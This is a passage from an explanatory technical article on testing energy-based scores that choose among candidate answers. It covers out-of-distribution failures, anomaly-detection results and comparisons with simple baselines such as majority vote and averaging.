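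A last check at this stage is to search through more candidates than the finished system will. Wan and colleagues list three ways researchers validate a verifier: its agreement with human labels, the performance of a policy that learns from it, and its behaviour when a search is used to find its mistakes. If the product will use ten candidates, trying 1,000 on the labelled questions shows how close ten is to the point where low energy stops indicating a correct answer.

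### Unfamiliar problems

Everything so far assumes that future questions will resemble current ones. If they don't, an energy-based model may not give them a high energy. *Revisiting Energy-Based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Niimi, 2026) cites experiments from the late 2010s in which Nalisnick and colleagues found that deep generative models sometimes gave a higher likelihood, and so a lower energy, to data from outside the training set than to data from inside it.

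This can happen even when the model is perfect. Suppose each data point is a list of 1,000 independent numbers, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Leaving out a constant, the exact energy is

$$E(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} x_i^2.$$

Real data points nearly always have an energy between 455 and 545. A list of 1,000 zeros has the lowest possible energy, 0, although the process would never produce anything like it. The list of zeros is the single most probable point, but vastly more points have energies near 500. A test for unfamiliar inputs should therefore flag unusually low energies as well as unusually high ones.

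Energies can still be useful detectors. Niimi trained a deep Boltzmann machine, an older kind of energy-based network, on ordinary records only, and then used its energy to find unusual ones. The comparison was with an autoencoder, which compresses each record, rebuilds it and treats a large error as a sign of something unusual. The scores below are the chance that an unusual record ranks above an ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5:

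| Data | Energy | Autoencoder | Both ranks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers, where the few who bought a product count as unusual | 0.713 | 0.731 | 0.745 |
| Network connections, where attacks count as unusual | 0.995 | 0.993 | 0.995 |

On the bank data, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. Averaging their ranks beat either one alone on both data sets, though very slightly on the second. So the energy contains some information that the autoencoder's error doesn't.

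Another of Niimi's results fits the warning about likelihood. The score in the table leaves out an entropy term that belongs in the proper measure of how probable the model finds a record. Adding the term brought the score closer to the model's likelihood but made detection worse, because the term was larger for the unusual records and cancelled part of the signal.

All of this concerns whether an input is unusual, but an ordinary question can still get a wrong answer. To test an energy that scores answers, the labelled set should include whole categories that training left out, such as longer problems, a new subject or a different generator. The ranking and calibration tests have to be repeated on each category. In Oarga and Du's 3-SAT experiments, for example, the training problems had 10 to 20 variables. Going from 20 to 50 variables cut the number of fully correct answers from 91 to 43,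 although the rule for a single clause was the same.

### Simpler scores on the same candidates

An energy score can pass every test above and still select correct answers no better than simpler methods do. Evaluations should therefore compare it with three such methods choosing from the same candidates: a majority vote, the generator's own probability, and a plain classifier of the same size trained on the same correctness labels.

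*Energy-guided Recursive Model* reports an appendix test of a version of EqR trained with a built-in energy, unlike the hand-written one in ERM. The researchers drew 16 candidates for each of 2,048 Sudokus. A single run solved 66.0% of the puzzles, and choosing the lowest-energy candidate raised this to 76.9%. Choosing the candidate in which the network was most confident solved exactly the same number, 1,574, so the improvement is not strong support for using the energy in particular.

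The paper also makes the comparison with averaging that Gladstone and colleagues left out. It used an energy-based transformer with 45 million parameters and eight candidate runs on ordinary web text:

| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| First candidate | 44.189 |
| Candidate with the lowest total energy | 44.180 |
| Average of the eight candidates | 44.147 |

Both gains are tiny because the candidates hardly differed, but averaging, which ignores the energy, gained more than four times as much as selecting by it. This test differs from the original experiment because the researchers chose among whole runs rather than among predictions for each token, and because the text was familiar. Still, it suggests that some of the original improvement could have come from having several candidates.

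Small differences between methods can also arise by chance. Every method chooses from the same candidates, so only the questions that one method gets right and the other gets wrong can show which is better. If the energy picks the right answer on 30 questions that the vote gets wrong, and the vote is right on 18 that the energy gets wrong, the energy leads by 12. But 48 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about one time in nine, so this lead is weak evidence that the energy is better.

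The plain classifier is the hardest baseline for the energy to beat. If it ranks candidates as well as the energy does, it is the better choice, because its scores can also be compared across questions.
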